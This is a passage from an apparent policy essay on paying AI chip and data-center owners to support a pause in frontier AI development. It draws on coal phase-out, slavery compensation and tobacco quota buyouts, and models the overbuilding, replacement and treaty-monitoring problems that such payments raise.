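She soon withdrew the suggestion, writing that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Trump administration officials said the idea was not on the table, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

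Some lawmakers suspected that a company might not need a formal promise of a rescue. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that month suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. If investors expected a rescue, they might lend too much even though officials had publicly ruled out a guarantee.

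Unlike a buyout, Friar's guarantee would presumably have covered ordinary business failures as well as losses from a new rule. The episode shows that a senior AI executive expected public protection against losses to bring in more borrowed money, but it does not prove that compensation for a slowdown would increase investment.

### The later debate about bailouts

In October 2026, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies. In the text, submitted by Casar (2026), they argue that past rescues without serious accountability encouraged excessive risk-taking. They oppose emergency loans, debt guarantees and capital injections for insolvent AI companies, and for financial firms that need rescuing because of their exposure to AI. Under their proposal, insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and federal help would go to workers and retirees.

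The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, endorsed the resolution, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Endorsing it is consistent with supporting a buyout, because the resolution covers only companies that fail when a bubble bursts.

The idea has some support on the right. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to embrace it on free-market grounds. Democrats then won the House in November, and the resolution's co-leader, Maxine Waters, is expected to chair the committee that oversees banks, according to *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026). But the resolution would only express the House's opinion, so it could not prevent a later rescue.

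Critics of the industry want a broader refusal of public money. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to rule out public money for the industry's financial troubles under any circumstances. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) argues that the government is already shielding AI companies through a bill that gives them many benefits.

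Nvidia's shares rose sharply in November after President Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as its chief executive, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and the former labor secretary Robert Reich warned that the episode could lead to a taxpayer bailout. Investors may have concluded that the president would act to protect the company's value, even though no public money went to its shareholders.

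### Setting a cut-off date

A cut-off date is meant to make compensation a fixed sum. Suppose the company in the example owns 64 of hardware on that date, and the law promises to repay 64 after a stop. Later purchases would not raise the payment, so the company has no reason to go beyond 64.

In his 1989 paper, Kaplow describes an ideal version in which the government announces that it will never again compensate anyone for a change in policy, and fully compensates owners only for the losses the announcement itself causes. For AI, the government could announce that chips bought from then on would earn no compensation, and at the same time pay owners for the fall in the value of their existing chips.

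The date for fixing the payment should not be far in the future. Shapiro describes an owner whose building is about to be demolished for a new highway, but whose compensation still depends on the property's value. Spending another $5,000 on the property would raise the payment by $10,000, so the owner improves the building. If the payment had already been fixed, the owner would spend nothing.

AI companies could respond the same way to a law that gave them six months' notice. The four largest companies may spend about $985 billion in 2027, or $82 billion a month. Bringing three months of purchases forward would add almost $250 billion to the hardware that qualified for payment. A chip shortage might limit this, but companies could sign contracts much faster than they could take delivery. The law would therefore need to count only hardware that was installed and working on the cutoff date,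 and to list each chip individually so that owners could not swap in new ones.

To prevent a rush while lawmakers debate, a law could backdate the cut-off to the day the bill was introduced. Owners would complain that they had bought chips lawfully in the meantime. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was unsympathetic to a similar complaint from nuclear operators, and protected only what they had spent after parliament voted to extend the lives of their plants.

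A cut-off date would matter most for training caps and short pauses, because if the US government seized chips, it would have to pay for them no matter when the owner bought them.

### Paying less than the full loss

Limiting payment to depreciated cost would save money but might not prevent overbuilding. Suppose any stop would come halfway through the hardware's life, when the company has earned half the revenue and written off half the cost. Without compensation, the company invests 81. If the state repays the remaining half of the cost, the company invests 100 again. The state would pay 50 instead of the 100 in lost revenue, but the incentive to overbuild would be just as strong.

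The result could be worse if book values fall more slowly than market prices. If a chip has a book value of 50 but would sell for only 30, an owner who is paid book value would profit from a stop. Paying the lower of the chip's book value and its market value just before the announcement would avoid this.

Paying only part of the loss works better. If the state repays a share g of lost revenue, the company in the original example buys hardware until √K reaches 8 + 2g.

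| Share of lost revenue repaid | Investment | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 0 |
| 25% | 72 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 81 | 1 |
| 75% | 90 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 100 | 4 |

Repaying half the loss causes only a quarter as much waste as repaying all of it, because the first few units of extra hardware are almost worth their cost. A government that wants to compensate owners without encouraging much overbuilding therefore has a good case for partial payment. North Carolina's old 50% rule for coal plants did not limit payment in this way, because utilities recovered the other half through ordinary rates.

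Companies might pass on the part of the loss they were supposed to bear. In Kaplow's 1989 model, owners who receive partial compensation buy private insurance for some of the rest. The compensation and insurance together can give them more protection than they would choose if they had to pay for all of it. He suggests that a ban on extra insurance could help. Such a ban would be hard to enforce for AI because a cloud company could instead ask a supplier or a larger customer to guarantee its loans.

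Paying only companies that would otherwise go bankrupt would be a poor form of partial payment, because it would reward those that had borrowed most and saved least. Kaplow similarly argues that limiting disaster aid to uninsured losses discourages people from buying insurance.

### Charging for protection in advance

A government could also sell the right to compensation. If it charged the company 20% of the revenue it promised to repay, the fee would be 4√K, which would reduce the company's expected profit from 20√K − K to 16√K − K. The company would then invest 64 again. Owners would still receive full compensation after a stop, but they would have paid for that protection themselves.

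The government would have to estimate the chance of a stop, and a low estimate would bring back some of the overbuilding. If it based the fee on a 5% chance when the true chance was 20%, the company would invest 90. Officials might prefer a low figure because a high one would alarm investors, and companies would certainly lobby for it. Even an imperfect fee on new chips would discourage some overbuilding and raise money for a later buyout.

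### Paying only companies that met safety duties

A law could deny compensation to any company that hid training runs, refused inspections or skipped required tests. In the example, the promise to cover lost revenue raises the company's expected profit from 64 to 100. The company would therefore accept safety duties that cost up to 36 to stay eligible for payment.

This would encourage safer behavior, but the company would still invest 100. To prevent overbuilding, the conditions would also have to limit size. If only companies with no more than 64 worth of hardware qualified for full repayment, the company would stay within the limit, because it would expect a profit of 96 there and less than 64 if it exceeded the limit and lost its protection.

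Kaplow compares such conditions to accident law, under which a careless victim may receive less compensation. He expects it to be very hard for officials to judge afterward whether an owner had invested sensibly. Clear duties set in advance would be easier to check, though a lab could meet all of them and still train a dangerous model.

The condition could also leave out the companies whose cooperation matters most. A lab that had broken the rules would receive nothing when a stop came, so it would have a strong reason to keep training or fight the order in court. The government might be tempted to pay it anyway, but if it did, other labs would learn that the rules did not matter.

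### Could a government hold to the date?

A cut-off date works only if investors believe the government will enforce it. Kaplow warns that if a government keeps paying after promising not to, people eventually ignore the promise. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, because the best policy to announce differs from the one the government will later want to follow.

This problem is worse for AI hardware because companies replace it quickly and buy more each year. The following estimate uses the earlier assumptions about depreciation and a cut-off at the end of 2026. It covers the four largest companies' purchases since the start of 2025 and assumes that they spend $985 billion in each of 2027 and 2028.

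| End of year | Book value with a right to payment | Book value without one | Share without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.01 trillion | none | 0% |
| 2027 | $0.85 trillion | $0.92 trillion | 52% |
| 2028 | $0.69 trillion | $1.69 trillion | 71% |

After one year, more than half the hardware would be unprotected. The owners and lenders, including pension funds and insurers, would say that a slowdown without payment might cause a financial crisis. A government that needed their support could easily decide to move the cut-off date. If investors expected this from the start, the cut-off would do little to limit building.

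A government could make the date more credible by requiring companies to accept it in writing when they bought large numbers of chips or applied for a permit. It could also require them to tell lenders which hardware had no protection. These steps would weaken any later claim that investors had been misled, although a new legislature could still vote to pay them.

The law might create a debt to every qualifying owner who had bought before the date, even if the government later decided that it could not afford to keep its promise. Germany's promise of a fixed output to its nuclear operators created a similar debt.

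Loan prices could show whether investors believed the government would enforce the date. If lenders believed it would, and thought a slowdown was reasonably likely, they would charge more for loans secured on unprotected chips than on otherwise similar protected ones. If they charged the same for both, they probably either expected a rescue or saw little chance of a slowdown.

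## Would the capacity that is bought out simply be replaced?

A buyout on its own would probably not reduce AI capacity for long. Closing a data center makes computing scarcer and more valuable, which gives other companies a reason to build. The seller could also use the payment to build again. To keep capacity down, a government would also have to limit new chips or training, and rival countries would have to accept similar limits.

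Suppose a 1% rise in the price of computing leads suppliers to offer 2% more and customers to use 1% less. If a government buys and closes 100 units of capacity, the price rises until suppliers have added about 67 units and customers have cut their use by about 33, so the government has to buy about three units to reduce use by one.

### Harstad's case for buying coal

Climate economists call this problem leakage. When a group of countries burns less fossil fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If the group extracts less instead, the price rises and others extract more. Most estimates of the extra emissions abroad range from 5% to 25% of the group's cut, according to Harstad's *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (2012).

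Harstad proposes that the group buy foreign deposits and leave them in the ground. It should choose deposits that are barely worth extracting, because their owners lose little by selling. Suppose coal sells for 60 a tonne today and will sell for 70 under the group's policy, and each tonne burned causes 15 of harm. A mine with costs of 20 would earn 50 a tonne, far more than the harm it causes, so the group leaves it alone. A mine with costs of 58 would earn only 12, so the group can offer its owner 13 and both sides gain. The group also has to buy deposits with costs of 65. They are unprofitable today, but their owners would start mining once the price reached 70.

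After the group has bought every foreign deposit with costs between 55 and 70, the price can rise to 70 without bringing any new foreign mine into production. The group can then reduce its own output without other countries making up the difference. In Harstad's model, the result is as efficient as if every country had joined.

That result depends on a fixed stock of deposits. Harstad warns that a higher fuel price would encourage countries to search for new deposits and invest in cheaper extraction, both of which would weaken the result.

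### Why chips are different

AI chips, unlike coal seams, can be manufactured, and factories are constantly making more. If a government buys chips without limiting production, it is just another customer, and its orders may even lead chip makers to expand.

Chips also lose value quickly and are close to worthless after about five years, so buying one prevents only a few years of use. Buying coal and leaving it in the ground can prevent its use for much longer, because it could still be burned in a century.

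A government that bought the cheapest chips to retire would get old, inefficient ones, which matter least for frontier training. In one version of Harstad's model, where fuels pollute to different degrees, the group considers the harm from each deposit as well as its cost. An AI auction could rank bids by price per unit of training capacity, much as Germany ranked coal plants by price per tonne of carbon dioxide.

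Chip factories resemble coal deposits more than chips do, because there are few factories and they take years to build. But one advantage of buying chips is that the buyer can ship them away or destroy them, whereas a coal deposit stays in the seller's country, whose government might nationalize it after the sale.

### What Germany did about its unused carbon permits

Germany faced a replacement problem when it paid coal plants to close. The EU limits the total number of carbon permits, so when a plant shuts, other companies can use the permits it no longer needs. The German Environment Agency's *Germany cancels emissions certificates linked to coal-phase out* calls this the "waterbed effect", because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

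The EU already has a partial remedy, the Market Stability Reserve, which withholds permits from auction when companies hold too many. Germany cancels permits to cover what the reserve does not. The German government's notice to the European Commission, *Mitteilung der freiwilligen Löschung von Zertifikaten nach Artikel 12 Absatz 4* (Bundesregierung, 2025), explains how the two work together.

| Permits in circulation across the EU | What the reserve takes | What Germany cancels |
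|---|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | 24% of the total each year | The part of the saving that the reserve has not absorbed |
| 833 million to 1,096 million | Everything above 833 million | Nothing |
| Less than 833 million | Nothing | The whole saving |

Germany first canceled permits in 2025, for the 2022 closure of two lignite units, Neurath A and Frechen. The closure avoided about 890,000 tonnes of emissions in 2023. Germany canceled 514,000 permits by selling fewer at auction, and the reserve accounted for the rest. At roughly €70 a permit, the treasury lost about €36 million in revenue, on top of what it paid the plants' owner.

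Argus Media's *Germany notifies EU of more ETS allowance cancellations* (2026) reports that Germany planned to cancel either 687,000 permits or none for emissions avoided in 2024, depending on how many the reserve absorbed. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* puts the EU total at about 1,023 million permits, which is in the middle range, so Germany's formula gives zero cancellations.

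A zero is reassuring only if the permits in the reserve never return to the market. The EU has been invalidating some of them, but the European Commission (2026) has proposed to stop. Semenova reports in *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* that the change had not taken effect when the EU published its total. If the change does take effect, companies might eventually use some of the permits that German closures freed.

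To estimate the savings, German officials run a model of Europe's electricity market twice, with and without the closed plants. The difference in emissions accounts for other plants running more to fill the gap. But the calculation begins only when a plant has closed. Heyden, a hard coal plant that won a payment in the first auction, emitted 1.38 million tonnes in 2022, during the energy crisis, more than in any of the three previous years. It closed for good in September 2024. A government that had bought out AI capacity might also want it back in an emergency, such as a war or a rival's breakthrough.

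### Replacement within one country

No country caps AI training the way the EU caps emissions, so a seller could spend its compensation on new chips. Suppose a company bought a cluster for $10 billion two years ago and is writing it off evenly over five years. If the government pays book value, the company receives $6 billion. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, that $6 billion now buys 18% more than the original cluster provided. Even at 30% a year, the payment is enough to replace the whole cluster.

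Replacement would be fastest if the government bought only the chips, because the seller would still have an empty building with a power supply. Building a data center from scratch also takes less time than it used to. The fastest any frontier data center has been built so far is about four months, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

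If a company like Amazon promised not to spend the payment on chips, it could still buy them with other money. A contract could instead limit the total number of chips the seller owns, but the seller's rivals could still expand. The limit therefore has to cover the whole industry.

A ban on new data centers or large chip purchases would be fairly easy to check. A cap on training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would need closer monitoring, but it would still let companies add chips for uses other than frontier training. If a government gave companies tradable shares of a national training limit, it would have to cancel the shares of every cluster it bought, as Germany cancels permits. Any of these rules would cause most of the slowdown, and the payment would mainly compensate the owners.

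### Would a rival country continue?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* modeled a pause by a single lab. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends that model to two countries and asks how long they could keep an agreement to pause. The less advanced country, the follower, starts six months behind. At first, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops alone, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

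The benefit of stopping alone depends heavily on whether the other country continues developing AI after losing the race. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI removes the danger from the other. If the other country continues anyway, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

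When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the number of chips keeps growing. A country that starts a secret program later in the pause has more chips to use, so it catches up faster and leaves its rival less time to respond. The countries therefore need more monitoring to deter cheating as the pause goes on.

Gan measures monitoring by how often, on average, it would expose a secret program. In Gan's model, each country values cooperation at 2.5, cheating without being caught at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of cooperation. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, which limits what each country will spend on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, the most monitoring they will pay for would expose a secret program an average of 0.056 times a month.

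| Months into the pause | Time for a secret program to catch up | Detections per month needed | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.9 months. Gan also tested other assumptions.

| Change to the model | Last month the agreement can hold |
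|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Chips double every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | Never |

These dates are only illustrative. Gan chose the values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 without evidence about real governments, and assumed that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the model, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. If only reaching the most advanced AI first mattered, cheating would gain the follower little.

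For a buyout, the most important assumption is that the number of chips keeps growing during the pause. If both countries also stopped adding chips, a secret program would take just as long to catch up at month 24 as at the start, so the agreement would not get harder to keep for this reason. A buyout in only one country would not have this effect, because the other could still add chips.

Finke considers how an agreement to cap the computing power used for training would end. In his scenario, NATO members and China take part, while some countries with less capacity stay outside. None of the treaties he surveys sets a specific goal that would end the whole treaty once met. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organization works out when development could safely resume. Companies may spend the last months of that period preparing to restart, so Finke warns that the agreement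 might need extra limits to prevent this.

He would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He based the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data center large enough to compete. A government that had permanently closed its own facilities might not be able to respond that quickly.

### Better algorithms would make up for missing chips

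Even if nobody replaced the chips, companies would learn to do more with the ones they had. Finke notes that a cap on training compute would not stop AI progress, because algorithms and training data would keep improving.

If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to train a given model to a third each year, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters, and a government would have to buy many more of the remaining chips to prevent the model from being trained.

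| Share of chips removed | Time to make up the loss if needs fall to a third each year | Time if needs halve each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 1 year |
| 90% | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |

Removing 99% of chips causes a delay only twice as long as removing 90%. The real delay might be longer, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. Still, a single purchase could not limit AI capabilities indefinitely. Finke expects governments to raise the training cap in steps as AI becomes safer, but until then they might have to lower it to keep the risk from growing. They could also restrict research on algorithms, as Plan A does in the *AI 2040* scenario.

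### Renting capacity instead of buying it

A government could pay owners each year to keep their chips idle, as the US Conservation Reserve Program has done with farmland since 1985. Farmers offer fields and name the rent they would accept, up to a local maximum. Officials choose among the offers based on environmental benefit and cost. Contracts usually last 10 to 15 years, and a farmer who breaks one has to repay the rent with interest.

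When the US Conservation Reserve Program paid farmers to stop growing crops on some of their land, some may have planted other land instead. *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (Wu 2000) estimated that for every 100 acres the program retired in the central United States, farmers planted crops on 20 acres not previously used for them, and that this undid 9% of the program's reduction in water erosion and 14% of its reduction in wind erosion. *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?* (Roberts and Bucholtz 2005) disputed the estimate and found no convincing evidence that the program had caused the new planting. Replacement could be much greater for AI, because companies can order more chips, while farmers have only so much spare land.

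Land in the program can also return to farming when contracts expire. The program covered almost 37 million acres in 2007 but about 25 million in 2014, partly because Congress had lowered the limit and partly because high grain prices made farming more attractive. A shortage of computing power would similarly tempt chip owners to leave a voluntary scheme or ask for more rent.

Renting saves less money with chips than with land, because chips lose value while idle, whereas a field is still useful after ten idle years. Suppose a cluster cost 100, lasts four years and is one year old. Its book value is 75, and it loses 25 of that in each idle year. Leaving aside interest and resale value, renting costs less than buying if the pause lasts one or two years, and the same if it lasts three.

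Renting has a clearer advantage when nobody knows how long the pause will last. If there is a 40% chance that a three-year agreement collapses after one year, the expected rent is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 75 = 55, while buying at the start costs 75. Renting also lets the government stop paying an owner that breaks the rules. Rental contracts could have the same four-month notice period as the agreement.

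For a pause of a year or two, renting the chips is probably better than buying them, provided that companies cannot buy new ones and inspectors can confirm the rented ones are off. The government would not have to pay extra to keep idle chips ready for use, as Germany did with its lignite reserve, but owners could switch the stockpile back on. If a chip would wear out before the pause ends, the government should buy and destroy it, since this costs about the same as renting and shrinks the stockpile.

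### Paying owners in other countries

The United States and China would probably each pay their own companies, if they paid at all. Neither is likely to send billions of dollars to its main rival, and each would already gain from the other's restraint. Cross-border payments make more sense for smaller countries that host data centers but have little say in the agreement.

Conservation offers precedents for this. Harstad recounts that in 1987 two private groups bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000, and Bolivia agreed to protect almost 4 million acres of its forests and grasslands. He also mentions funds from the United Nations, the World Bank and Norway that pay developing countries to preserve forests. Countries in an AI agreement could set up a similar fund, with each contributing according to how much computing power it has.

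Countries might stay outside the agreement to collect payments from such a fund. In one version of Harstad's model with identical countries, only three join a climate agreement when there is no market for deposits. If members have to compensate each outside country for its whole loss, including higher fuel prices for its consumers, only two join. If they have to compensate only the fuel producers, every country may join, as long as demand for fuel does not respond much to its price. An AI fund should therefore pay the owners of chips but not compensate whole countries for more expensive AI.

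Harstad suggests leasing deposits instead of buying them where a government might seize them after a sale. For chips that stay abroad, yearly rent offers the same protection, because the fund can stop paying if the host country takes them over. Keeping new chips from reaching countries outside the agreement would be cheaper than paying to retire them later. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so members could restrict exports.

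## Does paying incumbents make a pause politically feasible?

Payment would probably weaken the opposition of owners who mainly fear losing money, such as lenders and the smaller cloud companies. It would do less to win over the leaders of the largest AI companies, who may care more about staying ahead of their rivals. It could also turn voters against the pause. Paying owners has helped governments pass laws that powerful people opposed, but Britain ended coal power without paying anyone to close a plant.

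The political case for a buyout rests on five claims:

1. Incumbents are strong enough to block a pause.
2. They would block it mainly because it would cost them money.
3. A payment could cover their loss at a price the government can afford.
4. The incumbents would believe that the money was coming.
5. The public would accept the payment.

If incumbents can't block a pause, the government doesn't need to pay them. If any of the other four claims is false, the government might offer the money and still not get a pause. Even if each claim had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five were true.

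### Why people vote against reforms that would help them

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that a majority can reject a reform that would make most people better off. Put in dollars, its example has 100 voters and a reform that would give 60 of them $200 each and cost the other 40 $200 each. Forty of the winners work in an industry that is certain to gain. The other 20 work in the same industry as the 40 losers, and nobody there knows in advance who will win. Each of those 60 people has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing it, an expected loss of about $67. All 60 vote no, even though they are rational and don't mind risk.

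Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that hurts most of them. But they then find out who lost and can repeal it, whereas if they reject a reform, they never find out who would have gained. Over time, this favors leaving things as they are. It may also explain why businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey disliked trade reforms at first but defended them strongly once authoritarian governments had imposed them.

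Compensation could get the reform in the example passed. If the 60 winners each gave up $133, the 40 losers could get their $200 back and the winners would still be $67 ahead, so nobody would have a reason to vote no. But once the reform was in place, the 60 winners would be a majority and could vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that this temptation limits what such deals can achieve, since people who expect to be cheated will reject the reform from the start.

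A pause in AI would create similar uncertainty. A cloud company can't be sure whether a shortage of chips would raise the value of its hardware or a lack of new models would reduce demand for it. Promising to compensate only the companies that lost out would reassure them more cheaply than paying every company, but it could encourage overbuilding.

A short trial pause might help by showing companies how a pause would affect them. Opposition could shrink if most of them coped, but if many did badly, those companies would know they stood to lose and could campaign to end the pause.

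### What past payments bought

| Case | Payment | Recipients | What the government got |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery, 1833 | £20 million | Slave owners | Abolition, followed by years of forced unpaid work |
| US tobacco, 2004 | About $9.6 billion | Owners of growing rights, and farmers | An end to quotas and price supports, but no new regulation |
| Alberta coal power, 2016 | C$1.36 billion | Three power companies | An end to coal power by 2030 |
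| Spanish coal mines, 2018 | €250 million | Miners and mining towns | Closure of 28 mines |
| German coal power, 2020 | Up to €40 billion, plus about €5 billion | Coal regions, plus plant owners | An end to coal power by 2038 |
| British coal power, 2015 | Nothing for closing | Nobody | An end to coal power in 2024 |

### British slave owners

In August 1833 Parliament passed a law that freed more than 800,000 enslaved people in the British Empire. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the £20 million for slave owners as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. That was about 40% of the government's budget at the time, according to Quartz.

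The slave owners were well placed to resist abolition. Up to 10% of the British elite benefited directly from slave ownership, according to a case study submitted to REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. One of them was John Gladstone, a politician who owned more than 2,000 people and had chaired an association of Caribbean planters and merchants. Quartz reports that he argued for compensation and helped to calculate it.

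The payment came to about £25 for each enslaved person, probably less than half the market price. The owners also received unpaid labor as compensation. Under a system called apprenticeship, most of the people they had enslaved had to keep working for them for up to six years. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* adds that these people could not travel, live or work freely. They received no money themselves. After protests in Britain and the Caribbean, apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early, so the owners kept the money but lost some of the promised labor.

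This is the clearest case of a payment helping to overcome opposition from powerful owners, though abolition might have succeeded without one. A large revolt in Jamaica had made slavery harder to defend, and many of slavery's supporters had lost their seats through the 1832 reform of Parliament. The deal also made the victims bear part of the cost of their own freedom, which an AI buyout would not do.

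The slavery payment was a much larger share of government spending than an AI buyout might be. At book value, compensating the four largest companies for permanently shutting down their recent hardware would cost about 14% of one year's federal spending. A government that badly wanted a pause could afford that, at least if owners accepted book value.

### The tobacco payment that lost its other half

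From the 1930s the US government supported the price of tobacco by limiting how much farmers could sell. Each farm with a history of growing tobacco had a quota, and many owners rented theirs to other farmers. By 2000 cheap foreign tobacco was taking sales from US growers, quotas had fallen sharply, and rents had risen. Farmers wanted the government to buy out the quotas.

Health groups wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* explains that people on both sides thought they needed to link FDA regulation to the quota buyout to get enough votes for either. The cigarette industry was divided over regulation. Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, supported it, while R.J. Reynolds called it "nothing more than a punitive measure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agreement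 Is Reached to End Price Supports on Tobacco*.

In July 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 for a tax bill that contained both the buyout and the regulation, according to California Healthline's *President Bush Signs Corporate Tax Bill Without FDA Tobacco Regulation Provision*. The House had passed only the buyout. Negotiators reconciling the two bills kept the buyout and dropped the regulation. Some senators threatened to block the bill, but it became law that October. The FDA did not get the power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

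Quota owners received $7 for each pound of quota, although quotas in Kentucky had sold for an average of only $2.58 in 2001. Active farmers received another $3 a pound. Tobacco manufacturers and importers funded both payments through a charge of about five cents per pack of cigarettes (Womach, 2005, *Tobacco Quota Buyout*). The buyout law also removed all limits on who could grow tobacco and how much, and economists expected production to rise.

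Congress might likewise keep a popular payment to investors and drop the limit on AI training meant to justify it. Supporters of a pause could make this harder by having the bill pay owners for each month a facility stays idle, so that the money would have no purpose without the pause. They would also have to be willing to vote against the whole bill if negotiators separated the payment from the pause.

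The tobacco buyout paid about 416,000 quota owners in 13 states an average of roughly $16,000 each, which gave many members of Congress constituents who wanted it. An AI buyout would lack this advantage because most of the money would go to a few very rich companies. Their shareholders are spread widely, but people who own shares through a pension might never notice the payment.

### Alberta and Germany

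In 2015 the Canadian province of Alberta decided to end coal power by 2030. National rules would already have closed 12 of its 18 coal units by then, but the other six could have run much longer. In 2016 the province agreed to pay their owners, TransAlta, Capital Power and ATCO, C$1.36 billion in 14 yearly instalments. The money came from a carbon charge on large industrial polluters.

Alberta stopped burning coal in 2024, six years ahead of its deadline. Paying the plants' owners was probably only part of the reason, because gas was cheap and the price of carbon was rising. The owners could also convert their plants to gas, so they kept much of their business. Similarly, an AI company would have less reason to oppose a pause if it could keep running existing models than if it had to shut its data centers.

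Germany tried to get all sides to agree before it passed a law. In 2018 the government set up a coal commission with 28 voting members from industry, unions, environmental groups, the mining regions and universities. In January 2019 all but one backed an exit from coal by 2038. Parliament then set aside up to €40 billion for the coal regions, about eight times what plant owners would receive. Environmental groups accepted a later date than they wanted in order to reach the consensus.

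The money has not made the coal exit popular everywhere. In the 2025 national election, the district around Cottbus, in the middle of LEAG's mining region, chose a candidate from Alternative for Germany, a far-right party that opposes it. Immigration and other issues also mattered, so we cannot infer from the result how many votes the aid won or lost.

Payments like these are common. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, by Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, found that of 43 countries that have set a date for ending coal power, every one with a large coal fleet and an ambitious plan also has a compensation policy. Excluding deals in which rich countries help poorer ones, about 65% of the money supports regional development, 23% goes to coal companies, and 6% goes to unemployment support and retraining for workers.

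This evidence doesn't fully support the title. A bigger coal industry can demand more money, but closing it also does more damage, so a government might pay more out of fairness alone. Comparing countries that made pledges also doesn't show how many others would have made them if they had offered to pay.

Nacke and colleagues also found that payments from a country's own budget never exceeded 0.1% of its national income a year, and suggest this may be close to the most that is politically feasible. Idling the four largest AI companies' hardware for two years would cost about 0.5% of US national income a year at book value. Governments have spent far more in wars and financial crises, but a pause that voters saw as ordinary regulation might have to cost much less.

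### How Britain ended coal power without a buyout

In 2015 the British government said it would end coal power within ten years, and the last plant closed in September 2024. Nacke and colleagues found no policy that compensated owners for closing, though some received subsidies to burn wood instead of coal or to keep their plants available in winter.

The owners of Britain's coal plants had little reason to resist closing them, because most of the plants were more than 40 years old and a carbon tax introduced in 2013 had made them expensive to run. Britain's last deep coal mine closed in 2015, so few miners were left to protest. The Netherlands also gave most of its coal plant owners time to close rather than money, though some of their plants were nearly new.

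AI companies are in a far stronger position than coal companies were, with new hardware and a growing business. A government could try to weaken them before a pause, as Britain's carbon tax weakened coal, by taxing the risks of large training runs or requiring companies to insure against them. Those runs would then earn less, so owners would lose less when they stopped. But Britain's tax had more than ten years to work. A government that feared a disaster within two or three years would have to act while the owners were still strong.

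### Votes in Spain's mining towns

Spain's agreement to close 28 coal mines is the best evidence on whether compensation wins votes. The Socialist government negotiated it with mining companies and unions in six weeks and signed it in October 2018. Miners could retire early if they were over 48 or had worked for 25 years. Younger miners got €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year of service and the chance to retrain. Mining towns got money for new businesses and for restoring the land. The agreement set aside €250 million to last until 2027, or about €150,000 for each of the 1,677 jobs at stake.

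The government called an election for April 2019. To estimate the deal's effect, *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. The Socialists' vote share had moved in parallel in the two groups over four elections from 2008 to 2016. In 2019 it rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities, with a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.1 points. For comparison, earlier research found that governing parties in Spain lost 1.6 points in places where an employer had moved jobs abroad.

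Payments to miners do not seem to explain the Socialists' gain, because it was no larger where more residents were miners. It was larger in Asturias, where more miners belong to unions. Union leaders had held local meetings to explain the deal, and some endorsed the Socialists just before the election. Bolet and colleagues conclude that the unions probably helped to persuade the wider community. But the comparison is between one province and two others, so something else about Asturias could be responsible.

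In interviews, people who took part in the talks stressed the plans to redevelop the towns. Surveys in coal regions have also found that people prefer spending on the whole community to spending only on workers. Other research suggests that people are more likely to see compensation as a bribe when it is cash than when it is a public benefit such as a park or a clinic.

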